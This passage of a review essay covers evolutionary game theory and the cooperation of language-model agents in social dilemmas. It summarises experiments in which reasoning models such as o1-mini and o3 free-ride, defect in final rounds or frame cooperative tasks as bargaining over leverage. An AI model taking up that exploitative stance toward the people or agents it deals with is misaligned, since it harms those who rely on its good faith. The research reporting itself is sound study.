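| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium to high, and this is the only comparison in the table that changes how much a model reasons while keeping the model the same. It is weak evidence, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of o3-mini at high effort (and one of o1-preview).

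The ordinary models also reasoned, in a sense, because all the agents had to explain each decision in writing. The prompt for choosing an institution also included the instruction to "reason deeply". The table therefore mostly compares two kinds of training.

Payoffs separate the two groups less clearly than contributions do. GPT-4o-mini contributed far more than o1-preview and earned less. Punishment explains most of this, because each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. From its contributions alone, o3-mini at high effort should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round, but it lost more than 10 to punishment and ended up below the 40 that agents get for doing nothing. Models that joined the sanctioning institution more often tended to contribute more, but the sanctions may not have caused this. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k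 Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage to a public goods game did not increase cooperation.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons that agents gave. The ordinary models argued for cooperation in about 92% of their explanations for contribution decisions, compared with 28% for o1-mini. O1-mini appealed to free-riding in 28% of its explanations and to equilibrium or rational self-interest in 36%. In one round it wrote that the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride".

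The ordinary models did mention their own payoffs, though, in about 85% of these explanations. Llama, for example, wrote that contributing everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This is doubtful, because when all seven agents share one pot, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. Llama was right only if its generosity brought it rewards or persuaded others to contribute. It also contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the pot grew by a factor of 1.2 or 2.5, so it may have been following a habit more than working out what cooperation was worth. Written reasons are also imperfect evidence of what caused a choice.

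### Newer models, with thinking on and off

The cooperation rates above come from older models, such as GPT-4o and o1, that people were using in early 2025. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including much newer ones, mostly in ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. Ten of the games measured cooperation. In these, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time with thinking off and 39.3% with it on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time with thinking off and 26.5% with it on. Thinking barely changed how often either model cooperated, though it improved both models' play in games of strategic depth.

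DeepSeek's R1 cooperated more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), the reverse of what Li and Shirado found in one-shot games. R1's rate was higher because it cooperated 23% of the time after a partner had defected, compared with 9% for V3, although V3 was slightly more likely to repay cooperation. A higher cooperation rate can therefore mean that a model is easier to exploit. Across all 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its reasoning capability was.

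*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects in much longer games. Seven open models played up to 500 rounds against copies of themselves, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as agents could see more past rounds, and it often declined less when they had to answer without written reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 7% of rounds with it. However, Liu and colleagues chose the hardest game for each model for this comparison. In three of the four games, Llama cooperated in every round even with reasoning and a memory of 80 rounds.

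What a model reasons about may matter more than how much it reasons. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on written reasoning from the public goods game that focused on long-run consequences. When the model had a memory of 80 rounds, its contributions rose from 50% to almost 100%, and its cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, which wasn't part of the training, rose from 17% to 96%. The researchers chose the training texts for their style of reasoning, whatever the decision, but 98% of the texts ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the argument.

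Reasoning can also make a model more likely to cooperate when cooperation benefits it. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. With reasoning, the models adjusted more to their partner's strategy. They also cooperated every time in the harmony game, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does, while models without reasoning sometimes failed to. That part of the experiment had only one run per model and condition.

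Some reasoning models withhold cooperation even when they gain nothing by doing so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 still wrote about withholding information, and used words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, although the task involved no market. This looks more like a habit of treating other agents as rivals, which could come from training, than the correct response to a selfish instruction.

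*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) isolates the effect of reasoning by changing only the procedure that one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, uses to reach a decision. But its experiments test whether play approaches a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't show whether reasoning makes the model cooperate less, because both steady cooperation and steady defection can be equilibria in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end.

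### Who earns more in a mixed group?

All the agents in each of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' groups ran on the same model, so no reasoning model ever had an ordinary one to exploit. Li and Shirado did mix them. They put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four, in every proportion, for ten rounds of the public goods game. In the first round GPT-4o contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%. With those rates, the average payoffs for that round are:

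| Group | Each GPT-4o earns | Each o1 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 |

In every mixed group, o1 earns 75 points more than GPT-4o. Both get the same share of the pot, but o1 keeps its own 100 points more often. Replacing a GPT-4o agent with an o1 agent also lowers every other member's earnings by 37.5 points, so a group of four o1 agents earns much less than a group of four GPT-4o agents.

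If a large population formed such groups at random, an agent that switched from GPT-4o to o1 would gain 37.5 points a round, whichever models the other three members were. Selection would spread o1 until everyone earned 120 points a round instead of 195, just as defectors take over in the baseline. GPT-4o could win only if groups competed with each other, or if agents of the same kind tended to be grouped together.

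Over ten rounds, o1's earnings advantage shrank because GPT-4o contributed less and less when grouped with o1, especially where o1 was in the majority. Meanwhile, o1 contributed slightly more than it had at first. In evenly mixed groups, the contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Li and Shirado report that o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, "at least in early rounds". No agent was copied or replaced, although they call these evolutionary games, so the experiment shows only the payoffs that selection would act on.

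They also report that groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points over the ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned only 740. These figures must exclude the points that players received each round, since a group that never contributed would still keep 4,000. With those points included, the totals are about 7,930 and 4,740, so the o1 groups earned 40% less, a smaller gap than in the published figures.

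The same distinction applies to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' payoffs. Llama's groups earned 46.8 tokens a round and o1-mini's 39.8, but this doesn't show that selection would favour Llama. If one o1-mini joined six Llamas in the same institution, all of them contributed their usual amounts, and nobody used sanctions, the o1-mini would earn about 61.5 tokens and each Llama about 48.2. If the Llamas spent five tokens between them on punishing the o1-mini, it would earn less than they did, although in their own groups Llamas rewarded far more than they punished. The o1-mini might also never join them, since it usually chose the institution without sanctions.

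### When partners can respond

Earning more than a partner isn't enough in repeated games for two players, because a defector may get only one good round out of each partner. Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a player who defects on a cooperator, who gets 0. It lasts ten rounds, and the players know this. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, the strategy on the left earns:

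| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat with a final defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 27 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit-for-tat with a final defection** | 32 | 9 | 28 |

An agent that always defects scores 14 against a tit-for-tat partner's 9, but two tit-for-tat agents score 30 each. If these were the only two strategies and agents met at random, tit-for-tat would earn more on average once it made up more than 1 in 17 of the population. GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperates, would do badly in such a population even though it rarely scores less than its partner.

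Defecting only in the last round earns more than plain tit-for-tat against either kind of reciprocator and the same against a constant defector, so selection would favour it. Once most agents did this, defecting in round nine as well would earn more, and cooperation could break down round by round, much as the claims fall in the traveller's dilemma.

Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour resembles this strategy. It cooperated 54% of the time in round nine but never in round ten, the final round, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Both models faced only simple programs, with one trial per opponent and game. Affonso lists both as non-thinking models, so a thinking mode can't explain the difference. Agents in Liu and colleagues' games could not have planned a final defection, because they were never told which round would be the last.

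## When can an ethical constraint spread among competitors?

When agents meet at random, an agent that always cooperates loses to defectors, which receive help as often as it does but never give any. Cooperation can spread only if cooperators receive more help than defectors do. That can happen when agents tend to meet others like themselves, when the same partners meet repeatedly, or when agents can tell whom they are dealing with. Each of these conditions has a threshold that follows from the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

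In that game, each player in effect starts with 1, and cooperating costs the player 1 and gives the partner 2. An agent's average payoff is therefore

1 − own chance of cooperating + 2 × partner's chance of cooperating.

### Meeting one's own kind

Assortment is the tendency of like agents to interact more often than chance would have it. Suppose that each agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, in which a share x cooperates. A cooperator's partner then cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)x. The gap is r, however common cooperators are. A partner's cooperation is worth 2 and an agent's own costs 1, so cooperators earn more than defectors when

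2r > 1.

Suppose cooperators make up 10% of the population. At r = 0.6, cooperators earn 1.28 and defectors earn 1.08. At r = 0.4, cooperators earn 0.92 and defectors earn 1.12.

This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, who studied helping between relatives in the 1960s. In general, helping spreads when r × benefit exceeds the cost. The intuition, as *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) explains, is that a gene that makes an animal help its relatives is probably present in those relatives too. For full siblings r is 1/2, which is exactly the threshold in this game. For half-siblings r is 1/4, so the benefit would have to be more than four times the cost for helping to spread.

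Assortment doesn't require kinship. Alger and Weibull imagine business students who form partnerships after graduating. A new ethics course converts 40 of the 100 students in one class, and half of all graduates choose a partner from their own class. A convert then has about a 20% chance of partnering with another convert, while in a large population hardly anyone else partners with one. The resulting r of 0.2 is well above zero but far too low for an ethical constraint to spread in this prisoner's dilemma. Companies could create much stronger assortment among software agents. If two companies each filled their departments with copies of a single agent, assortment would be high within each company but not between them.

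The threshold of 1/2 also depends on how much defectors earn from each other. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* studies cases in which competition lowers those earnings, so altruists can spread with a smaller payoff of their own. In the game here, a rare cooperator earns 2r while defectors earn 1 from each other. If competition cut that 1 to 0.2 and changed nothing else, rare cooperators could spread once r exceeded 10%.

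### Group selection

Groups are another source of assortment. Take two large groups of equal size, one with 90% cooperators and one with 10%, whose members play only within their own group:

| | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Cooperators' share before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly cooperative group** | 1.80 | 2.80 | 90% | 85% |
| **Mostly defecting group** | 0.20 | 1.20 | 10% | 2% |
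| **Whole population** | 1.64 | 1.36 | 50% | 55% |

The last column assumes that each agent leaves copies in proportion to its payoff and that the copies stay in its group. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in both groups, so the cooperators' share of each group falls. Their share of the whole population still rises, because most of them live in the group that grows. A cooperator here meets another cooperator 82% of the time and a defector meets a cooperator 18% of the time, so r is 0.64. With groups of 80% and 20%, r would be only 0.36 and the cooperators' overall share would fall.

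The advantage is temporary unless something keeps the groups different, since defectors keep spreading inside each one. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of 24, of whom 8 or 16 moved to another group in each generation. Players could make gifts that doubled in value, so the ratio of benefit to cost was the same as here. Groups sometimes competed, and the richer one was more likely to win. This competition did not reliably sustain cooperation, because the groups soon became very similar. Cooperative groups may also end up competing mainly against each other, so that when one wins, another loses.

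### Meeting the same partner again

Now suppose that two agents keep playing, and that after each round there is a probability d of another one. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − d) on average over the whole relationship. A constant defector who meets one of them earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 3 + d/(1 − d) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

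2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2.

At d = 1/2, a relationship lasts two rounds on average. Subtler cheating has the same threshold. An agent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, if there is one, so it loses on average when d is above 1/2.

It is easier to keep defectors out of a population than to displace them once they are established. Against a population of constant defectors, tit-for-tat spreads only once its share exceeds (1 − d)/d, which is 11% at d = 0.9 and 1% at d = 0.99. With a little assortment, tit-for-tat can spread without that initial share. At d = 0.9, even very rare tit-for-tat players do better than defectors if the assortment r is above about 9%.

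Programs that retaliate have done well in this game. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's two tournaments, won both. But as the encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality* points out, infinitely many strategies are equilibria of the repeated game, so tit-for-tat is only one of many norms that could hold once enough agents follow them. The threshold for d shows that cooperation can be stable, but it doesn't show that a population will reach it.

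Retaliation also works less well when agents can vary how much they give. Efferson and colleagues simulated repeated play in which players could respond to each gift with a larger or smaller one. Without group competition, generous players who responded with larger gifts often took over at first. But when everybody gave almost everything, how a player would respond to a small gift hardly mattered, so those responses drifted. This allowed players who increased small gifts but reduced large ones to spread. Players who always gave back less than they received then displaced them, and cooperation collapsed. Extending relationships from 100 rounds to 1,000 made little difference.

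Repeated play and group competition kept reciprocity generous when combined, but not separately. Generosity lasted because groups in which it was eroding lost often enough to groups in which it wasn't. The evolved strategies were often generous towards group members and stingy towards outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when people in Papua New Guinea played a one-shot version of the game.

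Tit-for-tat needs no ethical constraint when d is above 1/2, because cooperating with a retaliator is then the most profitable choice. According to Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson similarly regards this kind of reciprocity as a mechanism of selfishness, and holds that a test of morality needs a single encounter with no prospect of future gain. Philipps prefers a broader use of the word "morality", since reciprocity is one of morality's biological roots.

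### Recognising one's own kind

In a single encounter, cooperation can still pay if agents can recognise each other. Consider selective cooperators, which cooperate only with partners they take to be selective cooperators too. Each judges its partner correctly with probability q. The payoff formula then gives:

- 1 + q for a selective cooperator that meets its own kind;
- q for a selective cooperator that meets a defector, because it sometimes cooperates by mistake;
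- 3 − 2q for a defector that meets a selective cooperator;
- 1 for a defector that meets another defector.

Selective cooperators can resist a few defectors if 1 + q is greater than 3 − 2q, which means that q must exceed 2/3. If a share x of the population is selective, its members earn q + x on average and defectors earn 1 + 2x(1 − q). Selective cooperators therefore spread when

x > (1 − q)/(2q − 1).

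| Accuracy q | Selective cooperator among its own kind | Defector among selective cooperators | Share needed to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.60 | 1.80 | Cannot spread |
| 75% | 1.75 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.90 | 1.20 | 12.5% |
| 99% | 1.99 | 1.02 | 1% |

Assortment also helps selective cooperators at the start. When they are very rare, they earn q + r while defectors earn 1, so they spread if r is greater than 1 − q. At 90% accuracy, r must exceed 10%, compared with 50% for unconditional cooperators.

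Selective cooperators have an ethical constraint. One that has correctly recognised its partner could earn 3 by defecting while the partner cooperates, but it cooperates and earns 2. When agents can recognise each other, an agent known to take every profitable chance loses partners who would have cooperated with it. Hendrycks's example of the lawbreaking agent leaves out this response.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

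The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of ethics on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser takes whichever action benefits it most. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* describes a constrained maximiser as one that plays its part in the joint plan the players would have agreed on if they had bargained rationally, provided it is assured that the others will play theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the joint plan is mutual cooperation.

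Gauthier argues that a self-interested person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because others will make agreements with such a person that they would refuse to make with a straightforward maximiser. He assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. In the calculation above, this puts q between 1/2 and 1. Judging better than by guessing is therefore not sufficient, because the constraint fails when q is below 2/3. If the gain from cooperation were smaller, the required accuracy would be higher.

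*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) refines the argument by including accidental exploitation, which can happen even between two selective cooperators. At 90% accuracy, each has a 9% chance of trusting a partner that fails to recognise it and so defects. Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's argument may apply only to one rational person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition strategically, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

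That is a serious problem for a theory of rational choice but a much smaller one for a theory of selection, because programs that get copied when they do well can simply follow rules without having chosen them. A similar problem does arise for selection below the 12.5% threshold, where a constrained agent has too few partners to make up for its mistakes.

### Danielson's moral programs

Danielson, in *Artificial Morality*, a book from 1992, turned Gauthier's argument into computer programs. Philipps describes how these programs, written in the language PROLOG, could identify each other's strategies before a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Gauthier's agent became the conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson asked why it should spare partners who would cooperate anyway. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with agents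 whose own cooperation depends on it, and exploits the rest. If recognition is perfect, the program on the left earns:

| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Against defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
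| **Defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against any given opponent, no program does better than the reciprocal cooperator. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster" because it exploits the one type that never harms anybody.

Danielson replied with an evolutionary argument. In a population of conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everybody else, so they can become common by chance. They are also the only agents that defectors can exploit. Once they make up more than half of the population, a defector earns more than 2 on average and can invade. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving the unconditional cooperators out.

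Philipps finds the conclusion repugnant. He cites Gauthier's comparison with a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and says that when the rabbits are real people, the attempt to derive morality from rationality has plainly failed. The calculation is still correct. Selection between these programs favours an agent that keeps its word to those who can hold it to account and cheats everyone else, which is far from what most people mean by ethical.

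Agents that recognise a partner's strategy can also gain by bullying. Danielson also studied Chicken, another name for hawk-dove, where an agent that can see its partner's strategy does well by being tough with soft partners and soft with tough ones. Philipps observes that a credible promise wins cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while in Chicken a credible threat does. So better recognition wouldn't make a population more ethical in every situation its members face.

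### Imitators

Unlike Danielson's programs, most agents have to judge one another by a visible sign, such as a label, a style of speech or a record of good conduct. A defector may acquire the sign without the constraint. If selective cooperators accept the defector as readily as they accept one another, it earns 1 + 2q from them, while they earn 1 + q from each other. At 90% accuracy (q = 0.9), the defector earns 2.8 and the selective cooperators earn 1.9.

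In a population of only selective cooperators and imitators, the imitators score q more than the selective cooperators however common they are, just as defectors always score 1 more than cooperators in the original game. Reading the sign more accurately puts the selective cooperators further behind, because it makes them more likely to trust an imitator.

Imitators can fail for two reasons. One is that faking the sign reduces their payoff by more than q. The other is that the sign is hard to fake well. If imitators pass as genuine with probability m, they do worse than selective cooperators when m is below q/2, which is 45% at 90% accuracy. Agents that can read each other's code may have a sign that is hard to fake well, since the code produces the behaviour. A statement of values in a prompt or on a product page is much weaker evidence, because any competitor can copy the words.

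### When selection acts on preferences

The agents discussed so far follow fixed rules. An agent could instead have preferences and work out what to do in each situation, which is closer to how people behave and to how developers build learning agents. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. It treats what an agent wants as separate from its fitness. Agents choose actions that satisfy their preferences, the actions produce payoffs, and the payoffs determine which preferences spread. An agent that wants something other than its own payoff may still end up with a higher payoff than an agent that wants only that.

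Alger and Weibull ask which preferences are stable when nobody can see anybody else's. The answer is a type they call *homo moralis*, which gives weight to two considerations:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner did the same.

The second part is a version of Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only as one could want everyone to act. κ is the degree of morality, which ranges from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for a purely Kantian one. Alger and Weibull prove that, under fairly general conditions, the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment, r.

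In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting always adds 1 to an agent's own payoff, and each agent gets 1 more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. *Homo moralis* therefore cooperates when κ is above 1/2. Selection sets κ equal to r, so cooperation requires r above 1/2, which is Hamilton's threshold again. The switch from defection to cooperation can also be gradual. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, the stable type always defects if r is at most 1/4, always cooperates if r is at least 2/3, and mixes the two in between. At r = 1/2, it cooperates two thirds of the time.

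This result holds because a rare newcomer with different preferences meets its own kind with probability r. It therefore does best if it gives weight r to how well its behaviour does against itself. *Homo moralis* already behaves this way, so the newcomer can equal it but not beat it.

Morality in this sense differs from kindness. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a game in which two players earn something only if they choose different actions. In one country everybody picks the first action and earns nothing. A selfish visitor always picks the second action, which gives the visitor 1 and the local partner 2. A Kantian visitor, who asks what everyone should do, picks each action half the time. The local partner then earns only 1 on average, so the locals would rather meet the selfish visitor.

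Because assortment differs between settings, the theory also predicts that the same individual might be highly moral with family and quite selfish in a market. If agents can see which group a partner belongs to, they may behave morally only within their own group. Such ethics would serve poorly for an AI agent that deals mainly with strangers.

### Choosing partners

Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given and rule out partner choice and mimicry. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let two agents leave their partners for each other whenever they can agree on something better. If preferences are visible, selfish agents can fail because they get stuck in outcomes that are bad for both partners. Agents that care only about the pair's total payoff can also fail, because they may accept an outcome that gives almost all of it to their partner.

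Two other kinds of preference do at least as well as any competitor. Agents of the first kind insist on the highest total for the pair, and then want as much of it as possible for themselves. If they get too little, they can leave, pair up with their own kind and split the total equally. Agents of the second kind, which Wang and Wu call parochial, also care about the total but get no satisfaction from dealing with anyone except their own type.

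When preferences are hidden, only parochial ones keep their advantage. An agent that leaves a bad partner risks ending up with an impostor who won't behave as agreed, and this risk can keep agents with constrained self-interest where they are. A parochial agent gains nothing from staying with an outsider, so the risk doesn't deter it, and parochial agents end up together. Their preferences alone produce this assortment, without kinship or geography. But parochial agents are indifferent to everyone else, much like the strategies that evolved in Efferson and colleagues' simulations.

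### Altruism, spite or neither

If others can see an agent's preferences, those preferences can also change how others behave. Three researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent severe suffering from advanced AI, examine when this favours altruism. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game in which each player chooses a level of effort, and

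payoff = own effort × (m + s × partner's effort − own effort).

Here m is a positive constant and s is the spillover. When s is positive, each player's effort helps the other, as when two firms promote the same technology. When s is negative, it hurts the other, as when they compete for the same customers. Suppose that agents care about their own payoff plus α times their partner's. Earlier work had found a single stable value, α = s/(2 − s), so the sign of the spillover decides between altruism and spite. With m = 1, the results are:

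| Spillover s | Stable α | Payoff with these preferences | Payoff if both were selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 (altruism) | 0.469 | 0.444 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 (spite) | 0.156 | 0.160 |

An agent's preferences work as a commitment when others know them. If effort helps the other agent, a partner who sees that an altruist will work hard has reason to work harder too. If effort hurts the other agent, a partner backs down on seeing that a spiteful agent will push hard. Spite benefits whoever has it first, but once everybody has it, they all earn slightly less.

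A commitment of this kind fails against an agent that ignores it. When DiGiovanni and colleagues add agents that always choose one fixed level of effort, altruism and spite are no longer the only stable outcomes. If working out the best response also carries any penalty, however small, neither survives in a single game, and the only stable agent is one that always plays the ordinary selfish equilibrium without calculating.

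Altruism and spite can return when agents face several different games. An agent with fixed habits has to store a separate habit for each game, while an agent with preferences can apply the same α to all of them. In simulations with ten agents and two games, agents with preferences took over once the penalty for each stored number was large enough. An equal mix of games with spillovers of 0.5 and −0.5 produced mild altruism. When one game had a weak positive spillover (0.05) and the other a strong negative one (−0.75), the population became spiteful even if the harmful game made up only about 10% of play. When spillovers were weak in both games, the agents became selfish or returned to a fixed habit.

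DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learners trained together might acquire such preferences, since training methods often favour simple solutions. This depends on the agents being able to see each other's preferences. A developer who hopes for altruism also has reason to check the whole range of tasks, because a small share of highly competitive ones could be enough to produce spite.

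The penalty for complexity can also keep out newcomers that use a "secret handshake", copying the residents' behaviour when they meet residents and cooperating when they meet each other. Such newcomers can sometimes take over an inefficient population, but they are more complex than agents with a fixed habit. They earn no more than the residents do when they play against them, so even a small penalty can keep them out while they are rare.

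### Learners with moral rewards

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) study agents that have to learn how to act on their values. Each population contains 16 reinforcement learners that play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent sees what the others did last time, picks a partner and plays one round. Selfish learners receive the game payoff as their reward. The others receive only a moral reward, so a loss in the game affects their learning only if their moral reward reflects it.

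Each population has eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight. These are the four pro-social types:

| Type | What it is rewarded or penalised for | Cooperation in the whole population when this type is the majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | The two players' total payoff | About 70% |
| **Kindness** | A reward of 5 for cooperating | About 70% |
| **Deontological** | A penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time | About 60% |
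| **Equality** | Equal payoffs | Below 60% |

Four anti-social types have the opposite goals. For example, one tries to minimise the total payoff, and another, called aggressive, gets a reward for every defection.

Selfish and anti-social agents generally earned more in the game than pro-social ones, and deontological agents earned the least. The deontological agents learned to cooperate almost every time, but they tended to choose partners who defected, especially the aggressive agents and those that aimed to minimise the total. This fits their reward, which penalises them only for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time. All the agents make occasional random moves, so a deontological agent will sometimes defect by accident, and it is safest from the penalty with a partner who defects.

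The deontological agents could see who had cooperated, which is the information a selective cooperator needs, but they had no reason to use it in their own interest. Gauthier's constrained maximiser wants a high payoff and accepts a limit on how to get it, while these agents had only the limit. Their failure is therefore better evidence against one way of specifying a constraint than against constraints in general. Tennant and colleagues plan to study agents that combine moral and selfish rewards, which would be a fairer test.

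Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in most populations, and others did not shun them for it. The selfish agents cooperated most among equality-seekers, about 40% of the time. A majority of utilitarians had a weaker effect, and in those populations the selfish agents' cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training.

No agents reproduced in these experiments, so the game payoffs only suggest what selection would do. If payoffs determined which agents reproduced, the deontological agents would probably disappear first. The aggressive agents would then lose the opponents that gave them their highest payoffs.

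### Morality or only cooperation?

Many philosophers have used such models to explain where morality comes from. Brian Skyrms, for instance, showed in the 1990s that populations which divide a cake by trial and error usually arrive at equal shares. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, reviews the objections to interpreting this result as the evolution of justice.

Justin D'Arms and Philip Kitcher objected that it was unclear what the models were meant to explain. Explaining altruistic behaviour isn't enough to explain morality, since bees behave altruistically too and presumably aren't moral. Human morality also seems to require guilt, blame and other attitudes, which the models leave out and even suggest are unnecessary. D'Arms noted that a player who demands too much of the cake and gets nothing should learn from the loss alone, without any capacity for guilt.

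J. McKenzie Alexander, who had built many such models himself, went further and argued that no model of this type could distinguish agents that really punish or enforce a norm from agents that only act as if they do. Researchers can label a strategy "punish" or "enforce a norm", but the model works just as well in either case. Volkov illustrates this with a world where people recite a list of profitable rules each morning and follow them all day without feeling anything. The models would fit that world as accurately as they fit ours.

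Volkov answers that at least one respectable theory of morality can be modelled. On this theory, moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions, and psychologists often define an emotion by what sets it off and what it inclines a person to do. Anger, for example, is set off by bad treatment and inclines a person to correct the offender. A program can contain such a mechanism. In Volkov's demonstration, 200 agents on a network play the prisoner's dilemma, and some of them have a capacity for anger that makes them more likely to punish defectors and more reluctant to defect. An agent can have this capacity and still defect, so the model separates being moral from behaving well.

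The demonstration is weaker than the argument. Agents adopt or drop anger by comparing average payoffs, and those payoffs seem to include the satisfaction of revenge. In one example, this satisfaction adds 2 points, while taking revenge subtracts 0.5. So anger may spread partly because the satisfaction it brings counts as success, which is the confusion that the indirect approach was designed to avoid. Volkov calls the sketch "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger and concedes that evolutionary game theory can't explain what emotions feel like.

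For artificial agents, the testable part of this dispute is whether an agent keeps behaving well when doing so is no longer profitable. A reciprocator that cooperates only because d is above 1/2 and an agent that would never cheat a trusting partner may behave identically for years. If customers start switching suppliers after every purchase, d falls towards zero. The reciprocator then starts to cheat, and the other agent begins to lose money.

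## What happens to cooperation when populations of language models evolve?

Evolutionary models of ethics mostly use agents whose rules or preferences are specified in advance. A language model learns its behaviour in training, and even its developers may not know how it will act in a social dilemma. Since 2024, researchers have had populations of language models play such games and copied the successful ones. Cooperation survived in some populations and collapsed in others, and the outcome depended at least as much on the game as on the model.

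### Gifts between strangers

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. In every round they pair up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between donor and recipient for 12 rounds, and no two meet twice, so tit-for-tat can't work. Average holdings would reach 30,720 units if everyone always gave away everything, and would stay at 10 if nobody gave anything.

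Giving can still benefit the giver through indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. Before deciding, a donor learns what share of its own holdings the recipient gave away last time, what share the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three gifts.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, which they modify to write their own strategies. This continues for ten generations. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these agents know the rules, including that the best half survive.

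Over five runs per model, average holdings rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving 20% of its holdings, while one in the tenth generation planned to give 6%. For Claude, the opening gift rose from 40% to 62%, and the later strategy also gave less to anyone who had recently given under 24%.

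Cooperation among Claude agents didn't take off in two of the five runs. First-generation agents in those runs gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold of initial generosity, much like the one in the stag hunt. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if early generosity made no difference, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten.

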